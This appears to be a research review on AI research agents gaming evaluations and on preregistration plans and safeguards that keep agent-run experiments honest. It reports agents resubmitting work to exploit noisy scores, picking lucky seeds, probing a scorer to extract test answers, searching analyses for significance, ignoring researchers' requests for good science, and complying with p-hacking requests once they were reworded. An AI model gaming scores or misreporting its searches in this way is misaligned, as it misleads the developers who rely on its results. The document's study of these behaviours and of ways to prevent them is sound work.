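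The plan has to specify which data the analysis will include. Under the likelihood principle, an experimenter can ignore why sampling stopped. This is attractive when an AI agent runs the evaluation, because nobody has to trust the agent's account of what it would have done next. But the principle applies to the likelihood of all the data, so a Bayes factor computed only from the best of 20 runs is as misleading as a p-value from that run.

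## Do AI research agents rerun evaluations until they succeed?

AI agents repeated runs and kept the best result in at least two sets of experiments from 2026. In both, the agents received a score after every submission. There is more evidence on specification search, but none of the evidence on either practice shows how often agents do it in ordinary research.

### Picking the best seed

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for that of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a score, and they could submit as often as they liked. The score was the share of the performance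 gap that a method recovers:

score = (a − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and a is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

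In what Wen and colleagues call an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. The best-scoring model in each round owed its score partly to being better and partly to luck on the particular test questions. Because the questions never changed, later generations could inherit some of that luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between models. They had not predicted the behaviour, and they don't report how many agents did it, how many seeds the agents tried or how much it raised the scores.

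Training with many seeds can be legitimate. One of the agents' other methods, which scored 0.93, trained 16 copies of the model with different seeds and combined their predictions. Combining predictions reduces the influence of a lucky seed, while picking the best seed takes advantage of it.

Seed-picking probably explains only a small part of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.97. If the weak model's accuracy is 60% and the strong model's is 80% when trained on correct answers, that improvement is about 15 points of accuracy. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, picking the best of 20 seeds adds just under 2 points on average, or 0.09 to the score. Repeating this selection over generations could add more. But the agents' best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tests, where the researchers retuned its settings without changing the method.

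Wen and colleagues tested one of the agents' ideas at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to extract a good enough signal from the larger model. This result is weak evidence about seed-picking, because they tried a different idea, which had scored 0.78.

### Resubmitting the same work

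Researchers at Arcadia Impact, which studies automated safety research, saw agents exploit a noisy score by submitting repeatedly to get a high result by chance. In each run, a team of four to six Claude agents submitted a couple of hundred findings to a shared leaderboard, typically over about 16 hours. Either a test that the agents couldn't see or a model acting as a judge scored each submission.

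One task was to teach a model some made-up concepts without making it incoherent. An agent concluded that the hidden test's scores were mostly noise, then made at least ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings to get a high score by chance. The researcher in charge had thought the run went well. The team found the behaviour by copying the agents' conversations partway through and asking the agents in the copies what they were trying to achieve.

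The behaviour was more widespread in a task with a vaguer goal. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, and a language model judged the post. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, and all of them ended up resubmitting the same work until it set a new record, which can happen by chance.

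The researchers intervened and asked for good science, but the agents prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. Agents behaved similarly in a second run, which used a different Claude model and had no interventions. In that run, one agent restarted without its earlier context, stopped resubmitting and began collecting data from an online forum. It went back to trying to maximise its score as soon as it lost first place.

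The researchers warn that the blog-post task may have encouraged the behaviour, because they had told the agents which conclusion to argue for and the agents may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable. That seems plausible, but it wouldn't explain the behaviour of the agent in the first task, which had no conclusion to defend.

The evidence is also thin. It comes from three tasks that the researchers chose as illustrations, two of which they ran twice. All the agents were Claude models. They could read each other's submissions, so five agents in the same run that reran evaluations until they succeeded are closer to one observation than to five.

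### Searching for a significant analysis

An agent with a fixed dataset can't draw new outputs, but it can change the analysis. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested this on 100 simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured at two times. The prompt said that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and invited the agent to explore. Two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models reported a significant main finding at these rates:

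| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Median number of tests counted in those reports | Share of those reports whose opening said the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 54% |

The rates range from 54% to 98%, whereas testing one analysis chosen in advance would give 5%. With about 100 datasets per agent, each rate is uncertain by at most about 10 points either way, so the difference between Luna and Opus is real for this prompt.

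The agents' individual analyses were sound. The researchers took analyses that Luna had chosen in a similar experiment and ran them on new data with no effect. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. The false positives came from choosing among analyses after seeing the results. If there were no effect, eighteen independent tests, one for each outcome at each time point, would have a 60% chance of producing at least one significant result. The agents could also pick subgroups and control variables, which gave them many more chances. Searching raised false positives much less in the earlier experiment with eleven language models, where every analysis used the same outcomes.

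The prompt asked for exploration, so these agents weren't breaking a plan. Many of them also disclosed the problem. Sonnet corrected for multiple tests in all of its significant reports and Opus in 96%, and they opened more than half of their reports by saying that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. But Luna opened 85% of its reports without giving a concrete reason to doubt the finding. No agent submitted a corrected p-value as its headline result, so any of the four would mislead a developer who reads only that number.

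Simulated data might be unusually easy to search, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with Luna on data from three published economics experiments. They reassigned the treatment at random in two of them and invented a treatment for the third, so there was again no effect to find. Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

They also tested whether an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They asked Luna to study the effect of a minimum-wage increase on employment in 410 fast-food restaurants and to report the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify. They then repeated the task on about 3,000 random subsets of 150 restaurants. Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original one, and in 7.2% of the others. The preference is clear but moderate, and Luna often used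 the same measure of employment even when another would have looked more significant. A later section covers how such replays can correct a p-value.

Agents comply less readily with direct requests for a false result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex reanalysed data from four published papers with null results. Both agents refused an explicit request to search for significance, but rewording the request could get them to comply. The sessions covered only four papers and two models that are no longer the latest.

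Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) built an agent that helps staff at Meta analyse product experiments, and they report on its use in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*. In "a number of sessions" the agent recommended ways to reach significance, such as removing the results from unfavourable days. Some users sought this kind of help, for instance by asking whether the treatment was significant in any seven-day period. Daley and colleagues don't give a count, so these sessions could be a tiny share of the agent's use. But the sessions do show that a user can start the search for a significant result, and that with the agent each extra look at the data takes very little effort.

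### Selection built into the software

Some research systems select favourable results because their developers designed them to choose the best of several attempts. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write papers about them. Both systems run several versions of an experiment and use a language model to choose which to develop or report. That model can see the results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep for a single final check.

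Luo and colleagues gave this selection step five candidates, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data. Normally the test scores followed the same ranking. In the altered condition, the researchers reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. A selection step that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates in both conditions. Each percentage comes from 200 trials:

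| System and candidate chosen | Normal test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst candidate | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best candidate | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst candidate | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems favoured high test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 did so strongly. This bias arises because whatever makes the choice can see the test scores, and it needs no intent to mislead. Hiding the scores until the end would remove it.

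The agents' choice of benchmarks depended on how the researchers presented them. When Luo and colleagues showed The AI Scientist v2 the best known score on each of 20 benchmarks, 47% of the benchmarks it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when they left the scores out. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever their difficulty.

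Luo and colleagues also offered each system two equally valid accuracy measures and added labelling errors that lowered one more than the other. When the measures were listed in one particular order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the favourable one. They found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering measures. However, a reader who saw the paper from only one of these runs could easily think the system had chosen the measure for its result.

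It is also hard to tell from a paper alone whether only the best results were reported. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge which projects had reported only their best test results, as half of them had. It was right 53.5% of the time with only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time with the logs and code as well.

These experiments tested two systems on one artificial task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes. The systems ran on language models that are now old. The results are good evidence about how those selection steps worked, but they don't show how a current agent would behave if it designed its own experiment.

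### Agents that gave up favourable results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original papers' authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw outputs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. When a test on a second model seemed to overturn one agent's negative finding, which would have made a more exciting paper, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Seven of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to search for significance or cherry-pick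 results.

The agents also stopped well before they had to. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own automated reviewer had just rejected it. An agent rerunning evaluations until they succeeded would have used the remaining time and money.

However, Kirgis and colleagues defined gaming narrowly, counting only papers that deceived their grader into giving a high score for an attractive but unsupported result. An agent could choose its analysis after seeing the data without being counted as gaming. One grader wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several automated reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

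Dropping a claim can also be a statistical mistake. The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests with little statistical power, then presented the failures as substantive findings. This is the opposite error from rerunning a test until it succeeds, and it can be just as misleading. The evidence comes from only five runs on two questions, including two pilots and one run with GPT-5.6 Sol. It can show that agents don't always game their results, but not how many agents do.

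Claude Sonnet 5.5 was another exception in the minimum-wage study by Gunsilius and colleagues. It chose its original analysis in 90.2% of the subsets where that analysis looked favourable and 90.4% of the others, so its choice hardly depended on the result. In 97% of sessions, it declined to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. In one session, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

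Sonnet sometimes recognised the data as coming from a famous study and might have known which analysis to use, so the researchers disguised the names, dates and scales. Sonnet's choices became less uniform but still didn't favour significant results, with rates of 77.7% and 77.2%. However, the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials where there was no effect, so restraint on one task is poor evidence of restraint on another.

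### Why do they do it?

In both direct cases of selective rerunning, the agents were trying to raise a score they could see. A third Arcadia Impact task suggests that the visible score matters. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training, and their score reached its maximum almost immediately. They then devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods, and the same thing happened in a second run. The researchers think the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task because they had no score left to raise. The results of Kirgis and colleagues also fit this explanation, since human graders judged the papers in that study only at the end.

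These comparisons aren't controlled, because the tasks differed in much more than the score. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give many agents the same task, show the score to half of them, and count every run.

An agent may keep rerunning an evaluation for a better score even when told that the score is only a stand-in for the real goal. In one hobby project, a programmer gave Claude Fable an image-processing task and told it that performance on a separate hidden test was what mattered. The agent had to make 20 scored submissions, and the last 13 were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. This was a single informal run, but those submissions are hard to explain as an attempt to do well on the hidden test.

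The sessions run by Asher and colleagues show that the wording of a request can matter, but its effect depends on the model. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents took on views for or against immigration before analysing survey data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 usable analyses gave significant results that matched the assigned view, but none did with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. A finding about how one model responds to a prompt can therefore fail to hold for the next generation of models.

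Ignorance of noise can't explain the clearest cases. The Arcadia agents resubmitted their work because they had noticed the scores were noisy, and the agents analysing the simulated trials often counted hundreds of tests and corrected for them. Ignorance may still explain other behaviour, such as abandoning an idea after one small experiment, and it could have contributed to the seed-picking that Wen and colleagues observed. Choosing the best seed on a validation set is routine in machine learning, and the agent may have done the same with test scores.

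Intent is harder to establish, because an agent trying to maximise a score as instructed and one trying to deceive its user might each submit the same work 50 times. Concealment would be better evidence of deception, but when the researchers asked, the Arcadia agents described what they were doing, and many of the agents analysing simulated data disclosed their searches.

An agent's explanation of how it chose an analysis can be wrong. In another task from Gunsilius and colleagues, Luna looked at whether immigration reduces support for welfare programmes. While trying several outcomes, it described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but it then led with one outcome because that one had "the clearest negative estimate". When the researchers repeated the task on subsets of countries, Luna chose that analysis in 79 of 500 subsets where it looked favourable and 32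 of 500 where it didn't, so its choice did depend on the results.

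## What should the plan for an agent-run experiment contain?

An agent running an evaluation must make every choice its instructions leave open, and it can do so after seeing results. Most of the agents that resubmitted work or searched for a significant analysis broke no rule, because nobody had told them how many attempts to make or which analysis to run. A plan is good enough if two agents following it would run the same experiment, and if a stranger with the plan and the raw outputs would reach the same conclusion as the agent.

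### What each part prevents

An agent could measure deception as the share of deceptive answers, as an average severity rating, or as the share of conversations that contain at least one lie. If the training changed nothing and these measures were independent, an agent free to choose among them would find a significant change 14% of the time. The plan therefore names one primary metric. It also states a hypothesis that predicts the direction of the change, so that the agent can't present an unexpected rise in deception as the effect it was looking for.

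The plan should state the unit of analysis, so that the agent doesn't count ten rewordings of a scenario as ten observations. It should specify the exact model versions, prompts, settings and grader, so that the agent doesn't change the experiment partway through. It should also include a fixed file of questions and a fixed number of draws for each, so that the agent doesn't replace questions or repeat those that gave unfavourable results.

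The plan should state the smallest effect of interest and the error rates, which together determine the sample size. To rule out optional stopping, it should also state when the data will be analyzed, the stopping threshold for each analysis, and the maximum sample size.

The plan should include rules for exclusions, retries and crashes, because these can decide the result. Suppose an old and a new model answer the same 1,000 questions, and only the old model deceives on 123 of them and only the new one on 95. The drop is 1.90 standard errors, just short of significance. If the agent discards two of the new model's deceptive answers as malformed, the drop becomes 2.05 standard errors, which is significant. The agent can easily find two answers to discard among 2,000, and it may have a plausible reason for doing so.

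The last part of the plan states what decision follows from each possible outcome, including an inconclusive one. Without this part, an agent that gets an inconclusive result will probably run the test again.

### A plan for the deception test

This plan is for the running example. The model and file names are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new model answers a smaller share of questions deceptively than the old one. The claim covers these two models, not the training method. |
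| Primary metric | The drop: the old model's share of deceptive answers minus the new model's, in percentage points. Label every other measure exploratory. |
| Unit of analysis | One question, answered once by each model. Every question has its own scenario. |
| Models and settings | old-0412 and new-0503, temperature 1, at most 1,000 tokens, no tools, system prompt in system.txt. |
| Grader | grader-2.1 with the prompt in grader.txt. It marks each answer "deceptive" or "not deceptive" without seeing which model wrote it. Grade each answer once. |
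| Questions and draws | The 1,000 questions in questions.csv, none of them used in the pilot. Shuffle them once with seed 4127. The first 500 are batch 1 and the rest are batch 2. Send each question to both models at the same time. |
| Smallest effect of interest | A drop of 5 points. |
| Error rates | A two-sided false-positive rate of 5% across both looks, and at least 80% power to detect a 5-point drop. |
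| Looks and thresholds | Look after batch 1, with k = 2.80, and after batch 2, with k = 1.98. Calculate no scores at any other time. |
| Maximum sample | 1,000 questions. |
| Exclusions | Count refusals and truncated answers as not deceptive, and report how many each model gave. Exclude a question, for both models, only if an answer or a grade is still missing after the retries. |
| Retries | Up to two per request, with the same settings, and only after an error or an empty output. Treat a grade in the wrong format as an error. Never repeat a request that returned an answer. |
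| Crashes | Save every output on arrival, and resume at the first missing one. If a model version changes, or if the exclusions exceed 1% of the questions asked so far, stop and report "inconclusive". |
| Pilot history | Three wordings of the grader prompt, tried on 60 answers from old-0412. No outputs from new-0503. |
| Deviations | Run the planned analysis anyway, and report it beside the changed one. |

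At each look, let n be the number of questions with two grades, b the number on which only the old model deceived, and c the number on which only the new one did. The agent calculates

drop = (b − c)/n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

interval = drop ± k × SE

and then applies these rules:

- If the upper end of the interval is below 5 points, stop and reject the new training.
- If the lower end is above zero and the upper end is at least 5 points, stop and adopt the new training.
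- Otherwise, go on to batch 2. If batch 2 is already complete, report "inconclusive" and keep the old training. Any further test needs a new plan and new questions, and its report must include this result.

A third party can check the conclusion from three numbers. Suppose both batches are complete, with no exclusions. If b = 140 and c = 95, the drop is 4.5 points with an interval of 1.5 to 7.5, so the developer adopts the training. If b = 120 and c = 100, the interval runs from a rise of 0.9 points to a drop of 4.9, so the developer rejects it. If b = 125 and c = 100, the interval runs from a rise of 0.5 points to a drop of 5.5, and the result is inconclusive.

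The two values of k are O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for two looks. The sample is larger than the 715 questions calculated earlier for the mild pool, because the plan shouldn't depend on a guess about how often the models will disagree. Even if the two models deceive on unrelated questions, the power to detect a 5-point drop is about 83%. In the mild pool, the rules lead to each decision about this often:

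| True drop | Adopt | Reject | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 89.5% | 8% |
| 2.5 points | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 5 points | 91% | 2.5% | 6.5% |

A developer who doesn't want to ship a 2.5-point improvement might object to the middle row. The developer could use a stricter rule and adopt the training only if the whole interval lies above 5 points, but would then almost never adopt a change that cuts deception by exactly 5 points. It is better to choose between these rules before the run.

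### Two published templates

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapts the eight fields of AsPredicted, a widely used registration website, into a template for a final test on a model that doesn't exist yet when the researcher registers the plan.

| Topic | Vaccaro | Thomas and colleagues |
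|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, limits on tokens and time, date of access | Rule for choosing among future models |
| Prompts | Full text, word for word | Full text, as part of each condition |
| Sample size | Pilot data may determine it, by a rule stated beforehand | Number of items, with the dataset and its version |
| Stopping rule | None described | None |
| Invalid outputs | Exclusion criteria and retry limits | Definition, handling (such as one rerun, then drop or impute), and the rate at which to abandon the model |
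| Pilot history | Number of prompt versions, models tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses | No field |

Both cover the model's configuration more fully than the plan above. For instance, Vaccaro asks for the retrieval method and document collection if the agent looks things up, and for the evaluator's prompt and version if a model grades the answers. Researchers also have to confirm that they haven't begun collecting data.

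Sample size gets much less attention. Vaccaro lists "running variable numbers of completions and selectively reporting" among the ways to reach a desired result, but her account of the template describes no field for interim looks at the data or a maximum sample size. Thomas and colleagues ask for the number of items, which is enough if the researcher analyses the data only once. Neither asks for a power analysis, though Vaccaro's decision rule can include a minimum effect size.

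The registered study by Thomas and colleagues shows why the plan needs a separate field for error rates. In one task, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. The plan counted any configuration that chose the second day on at least 53% of 100 items as showing a false effect. A model choosing at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues set it low to catch shifts of about 3 points, and they say that a one-sided test at the 5% level would need 59%. But 100 items are too few to distinguish a 3-point shift from noise at any threshold.

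Vaccaro's option for staged designs is worth copying. A researcher can register a first stage along with rules for what happens next. For example, if pilot accuracy is below 20%, the researcher will add 500 tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they will switch to harder questions from a backup set. In the deception test, the agent could ask the old model 100 questions in the first stage to check that its rate is near 20%. If the rate were 2%, a 5-point drop would be impossible, and the plan could require the agent to stop.

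### A registered study that changed its sample size

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 language models play two-player games. Each model chose an action and sent the other player a message about it, without being told to deceive. They counted how often the message contradicted the action, and compared a competitive game, in which lying could help a player, with conditions in which lying was less useful.

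The researchers had registered the study with a power analysis, which gave a sample size of 138 trials per condition to detect an effect of 0.3 with 80% power and an alpha of 5%. The effect is measured on a standard scale for differences between proportions, where 0.3 is roughly a fall from 50% to 35%, or from 20% to 9.5%. They chose this small-to-medium effect because they had no strong expectations. The sample size is correct for the one-sided test they used, but a two-sided test would have needed 175 trials per condition.

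They ran 144 trials instead because they had prepared 48 different orderings of the instructions, to keep the order from affecting the results, and used each one three times. They disclosed the change and the reason. The reason is convincing because readers can check that 144 is the smallest multiple of 48 that is at least 138, so the results could not have influenced the choice. A plan that said "at least 138 trials, rounded up to a multiple of 48" would have made the deviation unnecessary.

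Other choices in the study affect its conclusions more than the six extra trials do. The 144 trials in a condition are rewordings and repeats of one game with one set of rewards, so they show how a model plays that game, not competitive games in general. The plan also called for a Holm correction. Eleven models misrepresented their actions significantly more in the competitive game than in one with no rewards, and four did so significantly more than in a cooperative game. After the correction, Taylor and Bergen report that the effect of rewards survives in four models. This probably means both comparisons were significant in those four, since most of the other seven had p-values below 0.001 in the no-reward comparison. A plan should specify whether a hypothesis with two tests requires both to be significant or only one.

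A plan for an experiment on a hosted model could include a rule for what to do if the model is withdrawn. One of the 18 models Taylor and Bergen studied was no longer available by the time they measured reasoning ability, so they left it out of that analysis.

### Cheap experiments and secret pilots

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which used GPT-3 as a stand-in for human subjects, Horton (2023) argued that registration is pointless when experiments are cheap, because the incentives behind a registry depend on each experiment having a fixed cost. The paper proposed instead making experiments reproducible at the push of a button, so that anyone could rerun them with slightly different wording.

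The conclusion of the February 2026 version no longer contains this objection. Horton, Filippas and Manning now warn that researchers can try many prompts and report only the favourable results. They recommend publishing the code and repeating each experiment under many variations that the researcher only partly controls. In one experiment, they asked simulated people with different political views whether a shop was right to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They then repeated the experiment in ten other languages, in ten rewritten scenarios, and in ten scenarios that a model had written to produce different answers.

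Such variations are a good test of whether a result depends on its wording. But Thomas and colleagues point out that the researcher still decides which variations to run and report. Vaccaro adds that published code leaves reviewers to find any problems, and they have little time and must pay for their own model calls. She also compares AI experiments with systematic reviews, which researchers register even though they can redo them endlessly at almost no cost. This shows that registering cheap research is practical, but not that it is effective.

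Horton's point about incentives is stronger when applied to secret pilots. An agent could run the experiment many times, register the version that worked, and then run it again as if for the first time. Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose the pilot history, so that hiding a pilot would mean lying rather than just leaving it out, though she accepts that a dishonest researcher could still lie.

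A secret pilot gives an agent less of an advantage if the registered run collects new answers. Suppose the training has no effect, and the agent secretly tries 20 sets of questions at temperature 1 and registers the set with the best result. That set did best only because of random sampling, and the registered run samples again, so the false-positive rate is still 5%. At temperature 0, the registered run would mostly repeat the pilot's answers, including the chance differences that made the set look best. The agent would also gain an advantage if the training reduced deception on some questions and increased it on others, because the agent could pick a set with more of the questions where deception fell.

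An Overleaf template for simulation studies addresses the same problem, which arises there because researchers can always regenerate simulated data. One suggested remedy is to take the random seed from a future event, such as a lottery draw. In the deception test, the developer could register a pool of 5,000 questions and let the next draw determine which 1,000 the agent uses. A secret pilot could then show how the models perform on the whole pool, but not which questions would count. This doesn't stop an agent from passing off old outputs as new ones. Preventing that depends on who controls the records.

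### One specification out of thousands

Even an honest plan tests only one version of an experiment, and Vaccaro's anchoring simulation shows how much the choice of version can matter. Its 2,430 versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the suggested number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index is zero when the suggested number has no effect, and is typically 0.3 to 0.6 in people. Across the versions, it ranged from below zero to above 1.

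Part of this range is probably sampling noise, and part comes from real differences, since there is no reason to expect nine models to respond equally to five different questions. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models show anchoring. The simulation also doesn't measure how often researchers choose a version for its result.

She replies that a plan can cover many versions if it lists them all and specifies how to combine the results. The developer could write four system prompts and give 250 questions to each, with the average drop over the four as the primary metric. This costs no more to run than a single prompt and supports a broader claim, but the result for each prompt is imprecise. In the mild pool, 250 questions can reliably detect only drops of about 8.5 points or more, so the plan should also forbid the agent from reporting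 the best prompt as a finding.

### Room for discovery

Requiring a plan for every experiment could discourage unplanned exploration of models, which has produced important findings. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. The Center for Open Science's *Introducing the simulation studies preregistration template* goes further and accepts that early studies, which only test whether an idea is feasible, may not need registration. It recommends registration mainly for later work that will guide other people's decisions. The same distinction seems right for agents. An agent looking for promising training methods doesn't need a plan for every attempt, but it does need one for the test that decides whether to adopt a method.

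An agent can also search freely if it keeps a log and its results get a final test on data it hasn't used. Shin (2026) tried this with coding agents that looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts. Several independent runs beat the standard methods in the original evaluation, but not all did on data held back until the search ended. The plan for such an experiment can be short, because only the final test needs to be fixed in advance.

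A plan can also turn out to be wrong. Vaccaro accepts that following a plan strictly sometimes forces researchers to report an analysis they no longer believe in, and allows deviations if they disclose and justify them. An agent can run both the planned analysis and the revised one with almost no extra effort, so the plan above requires both.

### Does preregistration work for people?

*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies, compared with 0.36 in others. A later study of psychology papers found positive results in only 44% of registered reports, which journals review and accept before the researchers collect data, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. The plans can't explain the whole gap, because accepting papers in advance also removes the journals' preference for positive results.

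*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) made a closer comparison by excluding registered reports and matching 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. Average effects were smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 compared with 0.36), but not significantly. Vaccaro wrongly cites this study as evidence that preregistration goes with smaller effects and more null results.

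It didn't show that preregistration has no effect on positive results either. The 99% interval is compatible with a share of positive results in preregistered studies from about 55% to 79%. Van den Akker and colleagues also counted nearly every result in the unregistered papers, not just the main one, which may hide a bias that mostly affects main results.

Preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 compared with 116 for other studies. They also based the sample size on a power analysis more often (55% compared with 23%). Van den Akker and colleagues also cite earlier work by Toth and others, in which fewer than half of preregistered studies (43%) had a stopping rule fixed in advance, compared with 2% of the rest.

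None of these comparisons can separate the effect of writing a plan from the effect of being a researcher who chooses to write one. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that such researchers may already be more conscientious. A developer who requires a plan for every agent-run experiment would avoid this self-selection, but would also lose whatever benefit came from the researchers' conscientiousness.

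The effect on sample size seems the most likely to carry over to agents, because an agent has to set the number of questions before it can run a script, and writing the plan forces someone to justify that number. But it may not carry over, since in another study that van den Akker and colleagues cite, templates that recommended a power analysis led to more power analyses but not to larger samples. The effect on selective reporting is harder to predict. Agents can search for favorable results much faster than psychologists can, so a plan has more to prevent, but they can also repeat a whole experiment before registering it, which few psychologists could do.

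## How can a plan bind an agent that runs its own evaluations?

A written plan doesn't stop an agent from running the experiment twenty times and reporting the run that fits the plan best. To prevent that, someone else has to control part of the experiment, such as the records, the questions, the scoring or the choice of model. Most of the safeguards in this section work this way, and the others correct the result to account for the agent's search across runs.

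### Logs the agent can't edit

The simplest safeguard is a server outside the agent's workspace that makes every model call and saves the prompt, settings, seed, output and time. A reviewer can then count the runs and either average them all or correct the best run's p-value for the number of runs. Wen and colleagues kept their agents' important logs outside the agents' closed environments, though they did it to prevent accidental deletion.

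This works only if the server is the agent's sole route to the model. An agent with its own copy of the weights, or a second account with the provider, can run pilots that never reach the log. Someone also has to check the log. Counting completed runs automatically should be more reliable than asking a language model for its opinion. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the language model's opinion was wrong 30% of the time even when it had the logs and code.

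Logs help less against specification search. They record the analyses the agent ran, but a valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had come out differently. In the minimum-wage study by Gunsilius and colleagues, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and corrected for them with Holm's method. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, even though the list was incomplete. When the researchers repeated the task on random subsets of the restaurants, the agent's count ranged from 6 to 194, and the repeats produced 129 different final analyses. A Bonferroni correction for just 38 analyses would have raised the original p-value to 1.

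### Caps on scored submissions

If an agent can submit work for scoring as often as it likes, it can keep the luckiest score. Wen and colleagues report that a cap on submissions suppressed gaming only when very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents used their submissions more carefully and gamed the score in the same ways. Wen and colleagues mention this briefly and show no data, so their report doesn't establish that ten is a safe limit.

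Capping the number of submissions also appears to be a weak safeguard. Cutting 100 equally good submissions to ten removes only about 40% of the exaggeration in the best score, according to the formula for the best of several runs.

Caps on submissions are more useful against agents that extract the test answers. Some of the agents that Wen and colleagues studied took the five test examples they were least sure about, changed their predictions one at a time, and checked whether the score rose or fell. Each answer takes one or two submissions to extract, so an agent with a cap of ten could learn only five to ten answers. Rounding the scores would also help. On a test of 1,000 examples, changing one prediction moves accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which rounding to whole points would usually hide.

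### One confirmation run on fresh data

The agent can search without limit if its result then has to pass a test that the search couldn't influence. For that test, someone other than the agent starts a single run of fixed size, with new random seeds and questions the agent has never seen, and reports the outcome whatever it is.

An agent may search until it finds an apparent drop in deception after a training change. If the change has no effect, a confirmation run with 903 questions per model has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop, however long the agent searched. If the change really lowers deception by 5 points, the run still has an 80% chance of detecting it.

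For a claim about a training method, "new seeds" must include new training runs. If the true deception rate varies between trained copies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of 20 copies will have a rate about 5.6 points below the average. Testing on new questions would confirm this difference because that copy really is better, so only retraining could show that the method had no effect.

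*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a system with several of these protections. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, in other models. A separate program scored the trained models, so the agents never saw a test question. The operating system blocked their access to an additional benchmark, which their instructions didn't mention. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its rationale after seeing the score, and a monitoring model compared the text with the code.

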